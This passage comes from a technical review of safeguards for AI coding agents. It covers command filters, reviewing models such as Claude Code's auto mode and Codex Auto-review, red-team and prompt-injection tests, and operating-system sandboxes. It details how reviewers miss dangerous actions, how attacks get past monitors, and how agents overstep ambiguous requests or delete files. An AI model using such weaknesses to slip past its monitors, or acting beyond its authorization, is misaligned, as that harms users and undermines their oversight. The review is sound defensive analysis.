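To avoid this trade-off, the researchers built a replacement filter called ShellPlan. It parses each command once, into a structured plan that lists the programs to start, their arguments and any files to open, so a shell doesn't parse the command again after approval. ShellPlan supports only part of the Bash language and escalates everything else.

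ShellPlan then checks each program in the plan against the policy. For 20 common utilities, it also compares the arguments with a list of permitted forms, so an unreviewed option triggers a prompt. It checks the arguments again after filling in variables and wildcards. If the plan passes, ShellPlan starts the programs directly through the operating system, without passing the text to a shell. It does not change the sandbox settings, because the researchers argue that approving a command should never loosen its isolation.

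An earlier version that parsed once but lacked the argument checks still allowed 32 of the 55 misleading commands. The final version allowed none of them, and none of the 4,174 test attacks across the study's six collections.

The researchers also compared ShellPlan with three alternatives on complete tasks. Ten models each attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones in each of the four setups. No one was available to approve escalated commands, so those commands failed, but the agent could try another approach.

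| Safeguard | Successful attacks, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 |
| One product's filter | 56 | 84 | 2 milliseconds |
| Reviewing model | 6 | 87 | 6.1 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.3 milliseconds |

The product's filter prevented so few attacks that the difference could be due to chance, and it reduced the number of harmless tasks completed. With the reviewing model, far fewer attacks succeeded and the agents completed about as many harmless tasks as with the product's filter, but checking added about six seconds per task. Only one reviewing model was tested, so another could give different results. With ShellPlan, no attacks succeeded in 90 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent. The team that designed ShellPlan also designed the attacks, which favours ShellPlan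 over the alternatives.

ShellPlan's lower completion rate came mostly from four of the ten harmless tasks, which were designed to cause refusals by asking for shell features that ShellPlan does not support. On the other six, which were ordinary development tasks, the models completed 49 of 60 runs with ShellPlan, 50 with the reviewing model and 53 with no safeguard. The six strongest models completed every ordinary task with ShellPlan, because they could usually find another way after a refusal. The four smaller models completed only 18 of their 40 harmless runs with ShellPlan, compared with 33 without a safeguard.

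Recorded sessions from other agents show that the number of commands ShellPlan accepts also depends on how an agent writes them. In one collection, ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In another, it accepted none of 108, because the agent began every command by changing to the project folder, which ShellPlan does not support. The researchers suggest adding support for this. Until then, a user of that agent would face a prompt for every shell command. Even with writing in the workspace permitted, ShellPlan accepted only 2 of 20 test commands that changed ordinary project files under one policy and 4 under another.

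### What ShellPlan leaves unprotected

The researchers prove that a plan that uses only the specified utilities can start only approved programs or trusted helpers and can write only to permitted files, apart from a few temporary and bookkeeping files. The proof assumes that system programs, the user's settings and the environment outside the workspace are trustworthy, and that each utility behaves as its specification says. The team tested the assumption about utilities on 1,213 command options and found no errors in how ShellPlan matched options with their values. Earlier audits of the code had found eight security flaws in the first round and six in the second. The third found one remaining edge case.

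ShellPlan's guarantee does not cover test runners or build tools, since they execute code from the project. With a test runner permitted, 44 of the 398 commands ShellPlan allowed went beyond the restrictions, and all 44 were test runs. Coding agents need to run tests constantly, so something other than ShellPlan has to contain one of their most common actions.

*ParseGap* also doesn't address approved commands that read files outside the workspace. A command that displays a text file can give the model a secret key even if it starts no forbidden program and changes nothing. ShellPlan could run such a command exactly as approved and still expose the key.

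### Filters alongside a sandbox

Filters are easier to use when a sandbox limits the harm from commands they miss. By default, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt, even if the user has a rule to ask about all shell commands. Rules for particular commands still apply. OpenAI likewise recommends rules for specific exceptions to Codex's sandbox.

Rules for particular commands can also distinguish between actions that a sandbox treats alike. Downloading a project and publishing changes to it may use the same permitted network address, but a user can require approval only for publishing. The rule will match the command in its usual form, which may be enough to stop an agent from publishing unfinished work by mistake. If the agent must never publish, it needs a credential that does not allow publishing.

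## Models that approve or block actions

Whether an agent may delete a branch depends on whose branch it is and what the user asked for. A command filter can't check either, and people who have to judge both at every permission prompt usually approve the action. A reviewing model can decide instead by comparing each proposed action with the user's request. In Claude Code, this feature is called auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283. OpenAI's Codex equivalent is Auto-review.

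### Which actions reach the reviewer

Claude Code applies the user's rules before the reviewing model runs, including rules that refuse a command or require the user's approval. It then allows edits to files inside the project, and tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, without review. The model reviews everything else: shell commands, web requests, calls to connected services, changes outside the project, and the launch of subagents, which are agents that work on part of the task.

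Many users have written broad allow rules, such as permission for any Python script, that would let the riskiest commands skip review. Auto mode therefore suspends rules that allow arbitrary code, though Anthropic concedes that its list of them will be incomplete. Narrow rules stay in force, and Anthropic warns that they can let through a destructive argument the rule's author didn't anticipate, without review. The `classifyAllShell` setting closes this gap by suspending every allow rule for shell commands while auto mode is on, though each command then has to wait for a verdict.

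### Two passes over the same transcript

When Anthropic described the design in March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed actions in two stages. In the first, the model reads the transcript and answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the answer is to block, the model reads the same material again, with the final instruction changed to ask for step-by-step reasoning before a verdict. The second stage reviews only actions flagged by the first, so it can release an action but can't catch one that the first stage let through.

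Both stages use more than twenty default rules about what to block. The rules cover irreversible destruction, data leaks, weakened security, reliance on outside code or services that the agent has no reason to trust, and actions that skip review or affect other people's work. The model is supposed to judge an action by what it does, not how it looks, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model should assess what the script does. By default, the model treats everything outside the working folder and the repository's configured remote addresses as external, but an organization can add its own servers and storage to the trusted area.

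The rules differ in how far the user can override them. Data leaks fall under a hard rule that neither an exception nor the user's request can lift, so a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The hard rule should also block a leak requested in a prompt that a stranger persuaded the user to paste in. Most destructive actions fall under softer rules, and the reviewer allows them if the user's message describes the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. Even the hard rules are sentences in a model's prompt, and for actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule instead.

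### What the reviewer does not read

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own messages because they can contain persuasive reasons for a bad action, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved it, and Anthropic wants the verdict to depend on what the agent did. It also removes tool results because hostile instructions can enter a session through them. If a file tells the agent to send the project's secrets to a website, the reviewer doesn't see the file, but it does see any attempt to send secrets somewhere the user never mentioned.

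The drawback is that when an agent tries to cancel a job the user didn't name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job number in a query or made it up. When Anthropic showed the reviewer everything, it did worse on overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript contains more of the agent's framing. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

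The reviewer also reads CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file for the agent, so a line such as "never force push" applies to both models. That file comes with the repository, so the repository's author can use it to address the reviewer directly. Anthropic closed a more dangerous route by ignoring auto mode settings stored in the project folder. Since August 2026 the reviewer has also received facts that the program itself looks up, such as whether a push would go to a public repository and whether a reset would discard uncommitted work.

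A separate layer scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds any. To succeed, an attack has to evade the scan or get the agent to ignore the warning, and then get the agent to take an action that looks like something the user wanted to a reviewer that never saw the hostile text. Subagents need their own checks because a subagent receives the main agent's instruction where the user's message would normally be, so everything it does would look authorized. The reviewer therefore judges the task when the main agent hands it over. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer reads its full action history and attaches a warning if something looks wrong.

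The agent receives a reason for each block and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the refusal, so a false alarm leads to one retry instead of ending the run. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code falls back to manual approval, which also limits how often an agent can try again. A scripted run with nobody present ends at that point. If the reviewer returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

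### Codex reviews only the exits

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer works alongside a sandbox and leaves its file and network limits unchanged. The reviewer judges only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as running a command outside the sandbox, opening a blocked network connection, or editing files beyond the writable folders. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a harmful command that isn't blocked runs with the developer's full access. In Codex, an unreviewed command still can't write outside the workspace, but one wrongly approved to run outside the sandbox can.

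OpenAI also gives its Codex reviewer different evidence. The reviewer sees tool outputs and the updates the agent has shown the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks to fill in missing context. It could therefore look up who owns a job, but hostile text in a tool output can also reach it. Neither company has published a test that isolates the effect of this difference. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews of the same turn. A user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again.

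Automatic review greatly reduces interruptions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions, so automatic review reduced them 240-fold, in line with the team's claim that sessions stop for approval roughly 200 times less often. That figure measures only convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would reduce interruptions even further.

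### What the vendors measured in spring 2026

Anthropic tested auto mode on real tool calls by its employees, on overeager actions from real sessions, and on generated attempts to leak data.

| Test | What it measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

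The second stage makes the product usable. The first stage alone would have stopped about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls, and the second released all but about 40 of those. But in both sets of dangerous actions, more than half of the final misses were actions that the first stage had flagged and the second released.

The 17 percent miss rate represents 9 of 52 actions. With so few cases, that result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. This range assumes a random sample, but the 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used its overeager test set to tune the first stage and to compare options for what the reviewer should see, and a system tends to do better on cases that shaped its design. Both problems suggest that the true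 miss rate is higher than 17 percent. The 5.7 percent figure is more precise, with a range of about 4 to 7 percent, but it applies to leaks that Anthropic generated, many of them deliberately disguised.

Even the low false-alarm rate adds up over a session. If each harmless call has a 0.4 percent chance of being blocked, a session with 26 such calls has about a 10 percent chance of at least one block. The payroll company Gusto has seen at least one block in about 10 percent of its sessions. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the reviewer is effective, but false alarms alone could account for it.

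Trębacz and colleagues estimated the Codex reviewer's false alarm rate using requests that OpenAI's own users had approved in March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of them. This method treats every human approval as correct, so if a user had approved a dangerous request, the reviewer's approval of it would also count as correct.

The team measured misses mostly on synthetic cases, since ordinary work at OpenAI contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer missed 9.7 percent of the overeager actions and 0.7 percent of prompt injections aimed at running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The miss rate for injections rises to 9.8 percent when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. The team says the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because it judged the harm not serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed. In a third test, on the hard part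 of MonitoringBench, the reviewer missed 3.9 percent of sessions. A session counted as caught if the reviewer rejected any action in it, even if some of the damage came earlier.

The miss rate of 9.7 percent is lower than Anthropic's 17 percent, but it comes from invented cases, while Anthropic's comes from real ones. Trębacz and colleagues also don't give the case counts needed to calculate a margin of error. They report that human and automated testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect a system of this kind ever to give firm guarantees. They don't offer Auto-review as protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

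### Why a reviewer that sees the danger still approves

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request but had not mentioned overwriting history. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic says the reviewer finds "approval-shaped evidence" but does not check whether the consent covers the full consequences of the action.

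This weakness is hard to remove because the reviewer needs the user's words to avoid blocking actions that the user requested, but it can then read too much into a loose remark. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A more capable model might read requests better, and Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at judging both risk and intention. But the transcript can't always settle what the user wants. A user who types "clean up my branches" may not have thought about whether that includes branches on the server. The safe response is then to ask, which means prompting the user again.

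Anthropic says whether 17 percent is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reads every command with care. Few of the paid testers in Anthropic's later study read that carefully.

### Attacks written to get past the reviewer

Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models for safety, attack the system. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, including the facts about repositories and uncommitted work. Apollo then tested the reviewer again with attacks it had kept back. The reviewer now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2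 percent of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12 to 7 percent.

The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the held-out set is the fairer test. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12 percent, the reported changes would leave it at nearly 8 percent. That would still be a real improvement, and it would suggest that the fixes work beyond the shared examples. Anthropic doesn't give false-alarm rates from before and after the changes, so it is unclear whether the reviewer got better at recognizing attacks or just blocks more actions. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot for learning how to test such monitors. Anthropic, which makes the product, took part in the exercise and published the figures in its announcement of auto mode as the default.

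A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection in a study commissioned by Anthropic. It wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. Most tested whether hostile content could make an agent leak data, commit fraud or help with phishing. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with Auto-review.

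The zero is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works, however. With all checks bypassed, the Claude models fell for only 0.09 percent of the attacks, or about 2 in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The agents themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The Codex results show a larger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol fell for 19.03 percent of the attacks in Full Access mode, and the rate with Auto-review was about 70 percent lower. Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the reduction can't be attributed to the reviewer alone. Auto-review may not have checked every attack either, since it judges calls to connected tools only when they need approval.

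Ten runs of one scenario are not independent tests, and no successes in 72 scenarios would still be compatible with attacks succeeding in about 4 percent of similar scenarios. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and supplied its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in both vendors' browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review in the week before Anthropic published the comparison. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, had predicted a disastrous security failure of coding agents for that year. He wrote that he would love to be wrong but wanted more independent confirmation. He had in mind attacks such as hostile instructions in a third-party package.

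### Harm in flagged sessions

Tests with invented attacks can't show how much harm auto mode prevents in ordinary use. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closer because the sessions involved real work. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity it tested.

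Users mostly chose their own mode, which limits the comparison. The comparison also depends on how often monitoring flagged sessions in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose, as an invented example, that monitoring flags 10 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Anthropic's reported rates would then mean 0.63 seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 under manual approval and 0.72 in auto mode, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic also drew only on accounts that had agreed to the use of their data.

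A subtler problem with the grading is that a model decided how explicitly the user had asked for each harmful action, which is the judgment the reviewer most often gets wrong. If the grading model also reads too much into loose requests, it would excuse some actions that auto mode wrongly allowed, and the 2.4 percent would be too low. Having people grade a sample without knowing which mode was used would help settle this. For now, the comparison is a reason to doubt that auto mode makes ordinary work more dangerous than clicking through prompts does, but it is weak evidence that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

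### Ambiguous requests and the 81 percent figure

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a university team with no product to sell, reports the least favourable result for auto mode. The team wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and removing stored build files. They varied how explicit each request was, how many items it could match, and whether it concerned a development or production system. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorized.

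The authorized and forbidden items were deliberately similar. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel a stale job for a ticket while another job for the same ticket, whose name differed by one letter, had to stay. The team ran the requests in containers with stand-ins for the real command-line tools, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and the actual auto mode as the reviewer. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorized, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142.

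| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Miss rate | Safe actions blocked | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by the reviewer | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |
| File edits, exempt from review | 51 of 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 | 0% |
| All | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |

The exempt edits were possible because each container kept its list of jobs or stored files in an ordinary file inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the expected command-line tool, it edited the list instead. Since auto mode exempts such edits, every unsafe one counted as a miss. Of the 51 unsafe edits, 49 came from the tasks about stored build files.

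Counting these edits is reasonable when measuring what auto mode as a whole stops, but the test setup makes the gap look larger than it would be in many real projects, because deleting an entry from a local list doesn't normally delete a file in cloud storage. Ji and colleagues point to settings where such edits could matter, such as projects whose files define servers or control data pipelines, although a later step usually has to put the edit into effect. Anthropic exempts these edits because people can inspect them through version control, but that helps only if someone does so before the later step runs.

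The edits explain only a small part of the gap between the 17 and 81 percent miss rates, since the reviewer still missed 70.3 percent of the unsafe actions it did see. When the tasks about stored files are left out, it missed 35 of 56, or 62.5 percent. The larger cause is the difficulty of the cases. Anthropic's 52 actions had seemed wrong to a person, either at the time or afterwards. Ji and colleagues built cases in which the right and wrong targets look almost the same, and a reviewer that sees no tool outputs has little information about who owns which job. The reviewer seemed to block actions on several items at once more often than precise actions on one wrong item, though Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks partly explains this. They say the two miss rates measure different workloads and do not contradict each other.

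On production systems, the reviewer missed 74.7 percent of unsafe actions, compared with 88.1 percent on development systems, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.2 to 34.8 percent. Some of that rise came from agents repeating a blocked command, since each block was counted separately. The agent finished 29.7 percent of tasks safely with all checks bypassed and 32.8 percent with auto mode. That difference is 4 tasks in 128 and could be chance, since each request was run only once. Auto mode helped most with restarting services, where the share of tasks finished safely rose from 43.8 to 59.4 percent.

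A Claude model labelled the actions as safe or unsafe. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6 percent. The bigger limitation is that the study covers one agent model and one version of auto mode, from April 2026. Anthropic's August account of its testing doesn't mention the study. It lists improvements related to git, data sharing and injected instructions. These would not give the reviewer information about who owns a cluster job, and they don't cover edits inside the project.

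*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, tested other agents instead of the reviewer. It found that they consistently overstepped underspecified operations instructions, across several models and agent programs. No one has measured how often developers give such instructions, or the reviewer's miss rate on an average working day. That rate is probably well below 81 percent, but the stress test gives good reason not to assume 17 percent for shared clusters and production systems.

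### Code the reviewer does not see

Even when the user's request is clear, the reviewer can miss harm caused by a program already in the project. *Shall We Approve?* tested this in October 2026 with 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a project file. With auto mode, 62.7 percent of the tasks ended in harm. In one of them, the user asked for a database migration, and the project's build file also dropped three tables. The command was exactly what the user had requested, so the reviewer had no reason to block it.

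The researchers then replaced only the reviewing step with Caper, their system for judging a command by the effects of a trial run. Harm fell to 6.9 percent. On a broader set of 682 tasks by another team, it fell from 14.8 to 10.0 percent. Both setups used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so the comparison is a fair test of auto mode's procedure, but not of the model that Anthropic uses. Without any approval step, harm occurred in 71.6 percent of the 102 tasks and 19.7 percent of the 682. The researchers ran those trials in a different agent program, so the results don't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

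Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and command but a clean tool. A reviewer model that read the full conversation without any record of the command's effects let harm through in 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8 percent of the twins. Asking it to predict the effects from the files involved reduced harm to 3.9 percent but did not change the false alarm rate. Only showing the reviewer what the command had done reduced both, to 7.8 percent for harm and 1.0 percent for false alarms.

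The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as for the reviewer without effects. The researchers built the set of 102 tasks themselves, which favours their design. They note that a hostile tool could detect the trial run and delay its harmful actions until later, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Neither set of tasks included a tool that did either.

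## Operating-system sandboxes on the developer's machine

Filters and reviewing models do badly when the danger is in a file the command uses rather than in the command itself. A sandbox can still limit the damage.

### How the kernel refuses a request

A program must go through the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, to read a disk or reach a network. It does this with a *system call*, a request to open a file, delete one or connect to an address. Normally the kernel checks whether the user's account has permission, then carries out the request or returns an error. For a sandboxed process, the kernel also applies a second set of rules, and the request must pass both checks.

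Suppose an agent runs a project's tests in a sandbox that permits writing only in the workspace, and one test tries to delete a photo from the developer's home folder. The kernel refuses the deletion and returns an error such as "Operation not permitted", even though the developer approved the test command and the developer's account owns the photo. Whether the test then fails or continues depends on how it handles errors.

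A sandboxed process passes its restrictions to every process it starts, and those processes can't remove them. The same limits therefore apply to the shell, the test runner and any package script the test runner starts, however the original command was worded.

If a sandboxed command sends a request to a program that was already running outside the sandbox, the sandbox's limits don't apply to what that program does. Docker, for example, manages containers through a background service with wide privileges, which receives instructions from other programs over a *socket*, a local message channel. Anthropic warns that opening this socket to sandboxed commands effectively gives them access to the host system. A sandbox therefore has to restrict such channels as well as files and network addresses.

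### Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp

On macOS, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and the code editor Zed can all use *Seatbelt*, Apple's built-in sandbox. It runs a command under a profile that sets which files the command and its child processes can read or write and which system services they can use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains why Cursor chose it. Containers would have limited agents to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, and a program the agent had written could then have inherited Cursor's trusted status. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, though Chrome still depends on it. If Apple removed it, all five products would need a replacement.

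A Seatbelt profile can also restrict access to system services. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, the editor's profile lets commands reach only the services that developer tools need and blocks those that could launch a program outside the sandbox, read the clipboard or record audio.

Linux has no single equivalent, so vendors combine several parts:

- *Bubblewrap* starts a command in a *namespace*, a private view of the system. It places real folders in that view as read-only or writable, and the command can't see a folder that bubblewrap leaves out. The view can also have no network connection.
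- *Landlock* restricts which files and folders a process can use, without building a separate view.
- *Seccomp* blocks chosen system calls. A seccomp filter has no easy access to the path of the file in a request, so it can't by itself allow one file and protect another.

Codex combines bubblewrap with seccomp. Claude Code uses bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter to block local sockets. Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp directly because its engineers found no existing project that supported its ignore file. Developers list files in it that they want to hide from the agent, and Cursor covers those files with locked copies that sandboxed commands can't read or change.

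Sandbox support is patchier on Windows. Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed on native Windows, so users who want its sandbox have to run it inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows. Cursor and Zed also run their Linux sandboxes inside WSL. Haugland says most of the sandboxing mechanisms Windows provides are designed for browsers and don't suit general developer tools. Codex and Gemini CLI do have native Windows sandboxes, although Gemini CLI's makes lasting changes to the security labels of the files it touches. Barbaste and colleagues compared eleven agents and found the fullest safety layer in Codex, which combines rules, a reviewing model and a sandbox that works on three platforms.

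The code that sets up a sandbox can also have flaws. Zed describes a timing attack in which a hostile agent asks for access to a harmless folder, then replaces it with a link to a sensitive one after the user approves but before the sandbox starts. The gap usually lasts a few hundred microseconds, but the agent can keep trying. Zed says its sandbox detects the swap and refuses to run the command.

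### What the sandboxes allow by default

Two of the five products clearly start with a sandbox on. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an operating-system sandbox as the normal way Codex runs on a developer's machine, and Zed turned its sandbox on for everyone in version 1.14. Anthropic leaves Claude Code's sandbox off by default, and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* tells users to enable theirs with a flag, an environment variable or a setting. Cursor is harder to classify. Its *run modes* lists default limits for sandboxed terminal commands, but Haugland reported in February 2026 that only a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox.

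| Product | On at the start? | Can read | Can write | Network | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Nearly the whole computer | Workspace, a temporary folder and folders the user adds, except agent settings and git hooks | Closed until a host is approved | Shell commands |
| Codex | Yes | Broadly, unless the user restricts it | Workspace and temporary folders, except git data and agent settings | Off | Commands the agent runs |
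| Cursor | For some requests | The file system, except hidden files | Workspace and temporary folders, except git hooks, git configuration and editor settings | Off until settings open it | Terminal commands |
| Gemini CLI (macOS default profile) | No | Broadly | Project folder | Open | The whole agent program |
| Zed | Yes | Most of the file system | Project folders and a temporary location, except git data | Off until the user approves | Terminal and fetch tools |

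Git is the version-control system most developers use. Hooks are small programs that Git runs automatically at certain points, such as when a developer commits a change.

All five restrict writing much more tightly than reading. This suits development work, because a compiler may need libraries from all over the disk but rarely needs to change anything outside the project. As a result, the defaults protect the developer's other files from deletion better than they protect secrets from disclosure. The clearest example is Gemini CLI's default macOS profile, which stops a command from erasing another project but lets it read a key and send it anywhere. Google also offers profiles that restrict reading or send traffic through a proxy, and a separate tool-level sandbox that covers individual actions such as shell commands and file writes.

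Starting conditions can also vary within a product. Codex recommends read-only mode for a folder that isn't under version control, because the developer couldn't restore an earlier version if the agent damaged the files.

### One deletion under different limits

In a hypothetical but ordinary accident, a developer asks an agent to clear out old build files. The agent writes a cleanup script that computes the wrong starting folder and starts deleting everything in the developer's home folder. That folder holds family photos, a second project, the shell's startup settings and the workspace. The workspace contains code committed to git, two hours of uncommitted edits and an untracked file of test data. The developer has no backups and no copy on a server.

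With a sandbox, the kernel blocks deletions outside the workspace that it would otherwise allow because the account owns the files. A typical cleanup script reports each error and moves on to the next file, so it eventually reaches the workspace, where it can still delete files.

| Files | No sandbox | Codex or Zed sandbox | Claude Code sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, second project, shell settings | Lost | Kept | Kept |
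| Committed code | Lost | Recoverable from git | Possibly lost |
| Uncommitted edits | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Untracked test data | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The restriction on writing outside the workspace protects the photos, and limits on reading or network access would have made no difference. Whether the committed code survives depends on how each sandbox treats the hidden folder where git stores the project's history. Codex and Zed make the whole folder read-only. In Zed, a sandboxed command can't write to git's data even if the user grants it write access everywhere else. Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration inside the folder, so a command can delete the history, but Claude Code can also commit its work from inside the sandbox.

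Even when Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without prompts, it applies the usual permission checks to a deletion command that it recognizes as aimed at a critical location, such as the home folder. Because this safeguard filters commands, it may not recognize a deletion inside a script.

If the developer had started the agent in the home folder, the photos and the second project would have been part of the workspace, and the write limit wouldn't have protected them. An agent that attributes the first errors to the sandbox may also ask to run the script again outside it, and approval would restore the conditions in the first column.

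### Fewer interruptions

Both published figures on the effect of sandboxes in everyday use come from vendors, and both measure interruptions. In October 2025, Anthropic reported an 84 percent drop in permission prompts. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies counted different events among different users, so the figures don't show that one sandbox is better. Neither announcement explains how the company made its comparison, and developers who use a sandbox may be doing different work from those who don't.

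The figures don't measure damage prevented either. Claude Code has two sandbox modes with identical limits on files and the network. In one, sandboxed commands mostly run without approval, while in the other they still go through the usual permission checks. Only the first can save many prompts, but both block the same forbidden writes. A vendor could also reduce interruptions by quietly letting more commands run outside the sandbox, which would improve the figure but weaken the protection. A better measure would compare the number of lost files or leaked keys with and without a sandbox, and neither company has published such a comparison.

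Fewer approval prompts could still help indirectly. If ordinary commands no longer need approval, most of the remaining prompts concern a new host or a folder outside the project, and developers may read them more carefully.

A sandbox also causes failures that the agent has to interpret. In Cursor's internal tests, agents often retried a blocked command unchanged. Cursor then rewrote the error messages to show which limit had blocked the command and, in some cases, to recommend asking for wider access. Agents recovered much better after that, but the recommendation may also lead them to ask to leave the sandbox when they could have worked inside it.

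### Secrets that a sandboxed command can read

Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so a command can read cloud logins and access keys anywhere on the computer unless the developer lists those files or blocks reading more broadly. Developers can also remove chosen *environment variables*, the named values a program receives when it starts, which often include access tokens. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that the sandboxes built into agents don't hide environment variables when they run inside a container.

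In Claude Code, a sandbox rule that blocks commands from reading a file doesn't apply to the built-in file reader, so the agent may still be able to read the file. The sandbox's list of allowed hosts also doesn't limit the built-in web tool. A sandboxed command could print a key into the conversation, and the agent could then try to send it out with a tool the sandbox doesn't cover. Whether that attempt succeeds depends on separate permission rules.

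Anthropic also offers a setting that hides the home folder and other places with user files from sandboxed commands but keeps the working folders readable. This protects secrets the developer forgot to list, but tools that keep their configuration in the home folder may stop working. Keys stored in the project remain readable because the agent needs to read the project.

### Planted files

Write limits don't prevent harm from planted files. For example, an agent can edit a build script inside the sandbox, and the developer may later run it in an ordinary terminal with full access.

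Sometimes code runs without the developer starting it. Zed warns that a *language server*, a background program that analyses code for the editor, may automatically execute parts of a project written in Rust. A second git repository nested inside the project is another risk. The agent can control its settings even though the main repository's are protected, and those settings can name a program for git to run. Some developers' terminals run git every time they display a prompt, which could be enough to start that program.

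The sandboxes protect certain files for this reason. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing the files that control its own permissions and hooks, along with the workspace's shell startup files, editor settings and git hooks. Developers can't exempt individual files. They can only turn off the file restrictions altogether, which a downloaded project can't do through its own settings. Cursor and Codex protect shorter lists of files.

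A list of protected files has the same weakness as a denylist of commands, because somebody has to think of every file that another program might run. The list also can't include ordinary code. Developers use coding agents to write build scripts, tests and source files, all of which eventually run, and a sandbox that made these files read-only would block most of the agent's work.

Zed advises developers to review changes before committing them and to turn off language servers that execute project code. That review comes too late if the developer has already run the tests in a normal terminal. Running the project's tests and builds under the same restrictions as the agent is more reliable, but developers have to do it every time, including when they open the project in another program.

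### Tools and commands outside the sandbox

Zed's sandbox, like Claude Code's, leaves out some of the agent's tools. It covers the terminal and fetch tools of Zed's own agent but not that agent's file-editing tool. Zed turns the sandbox on by default, but it doesn't cover other vendors' agents that connect to the editor.

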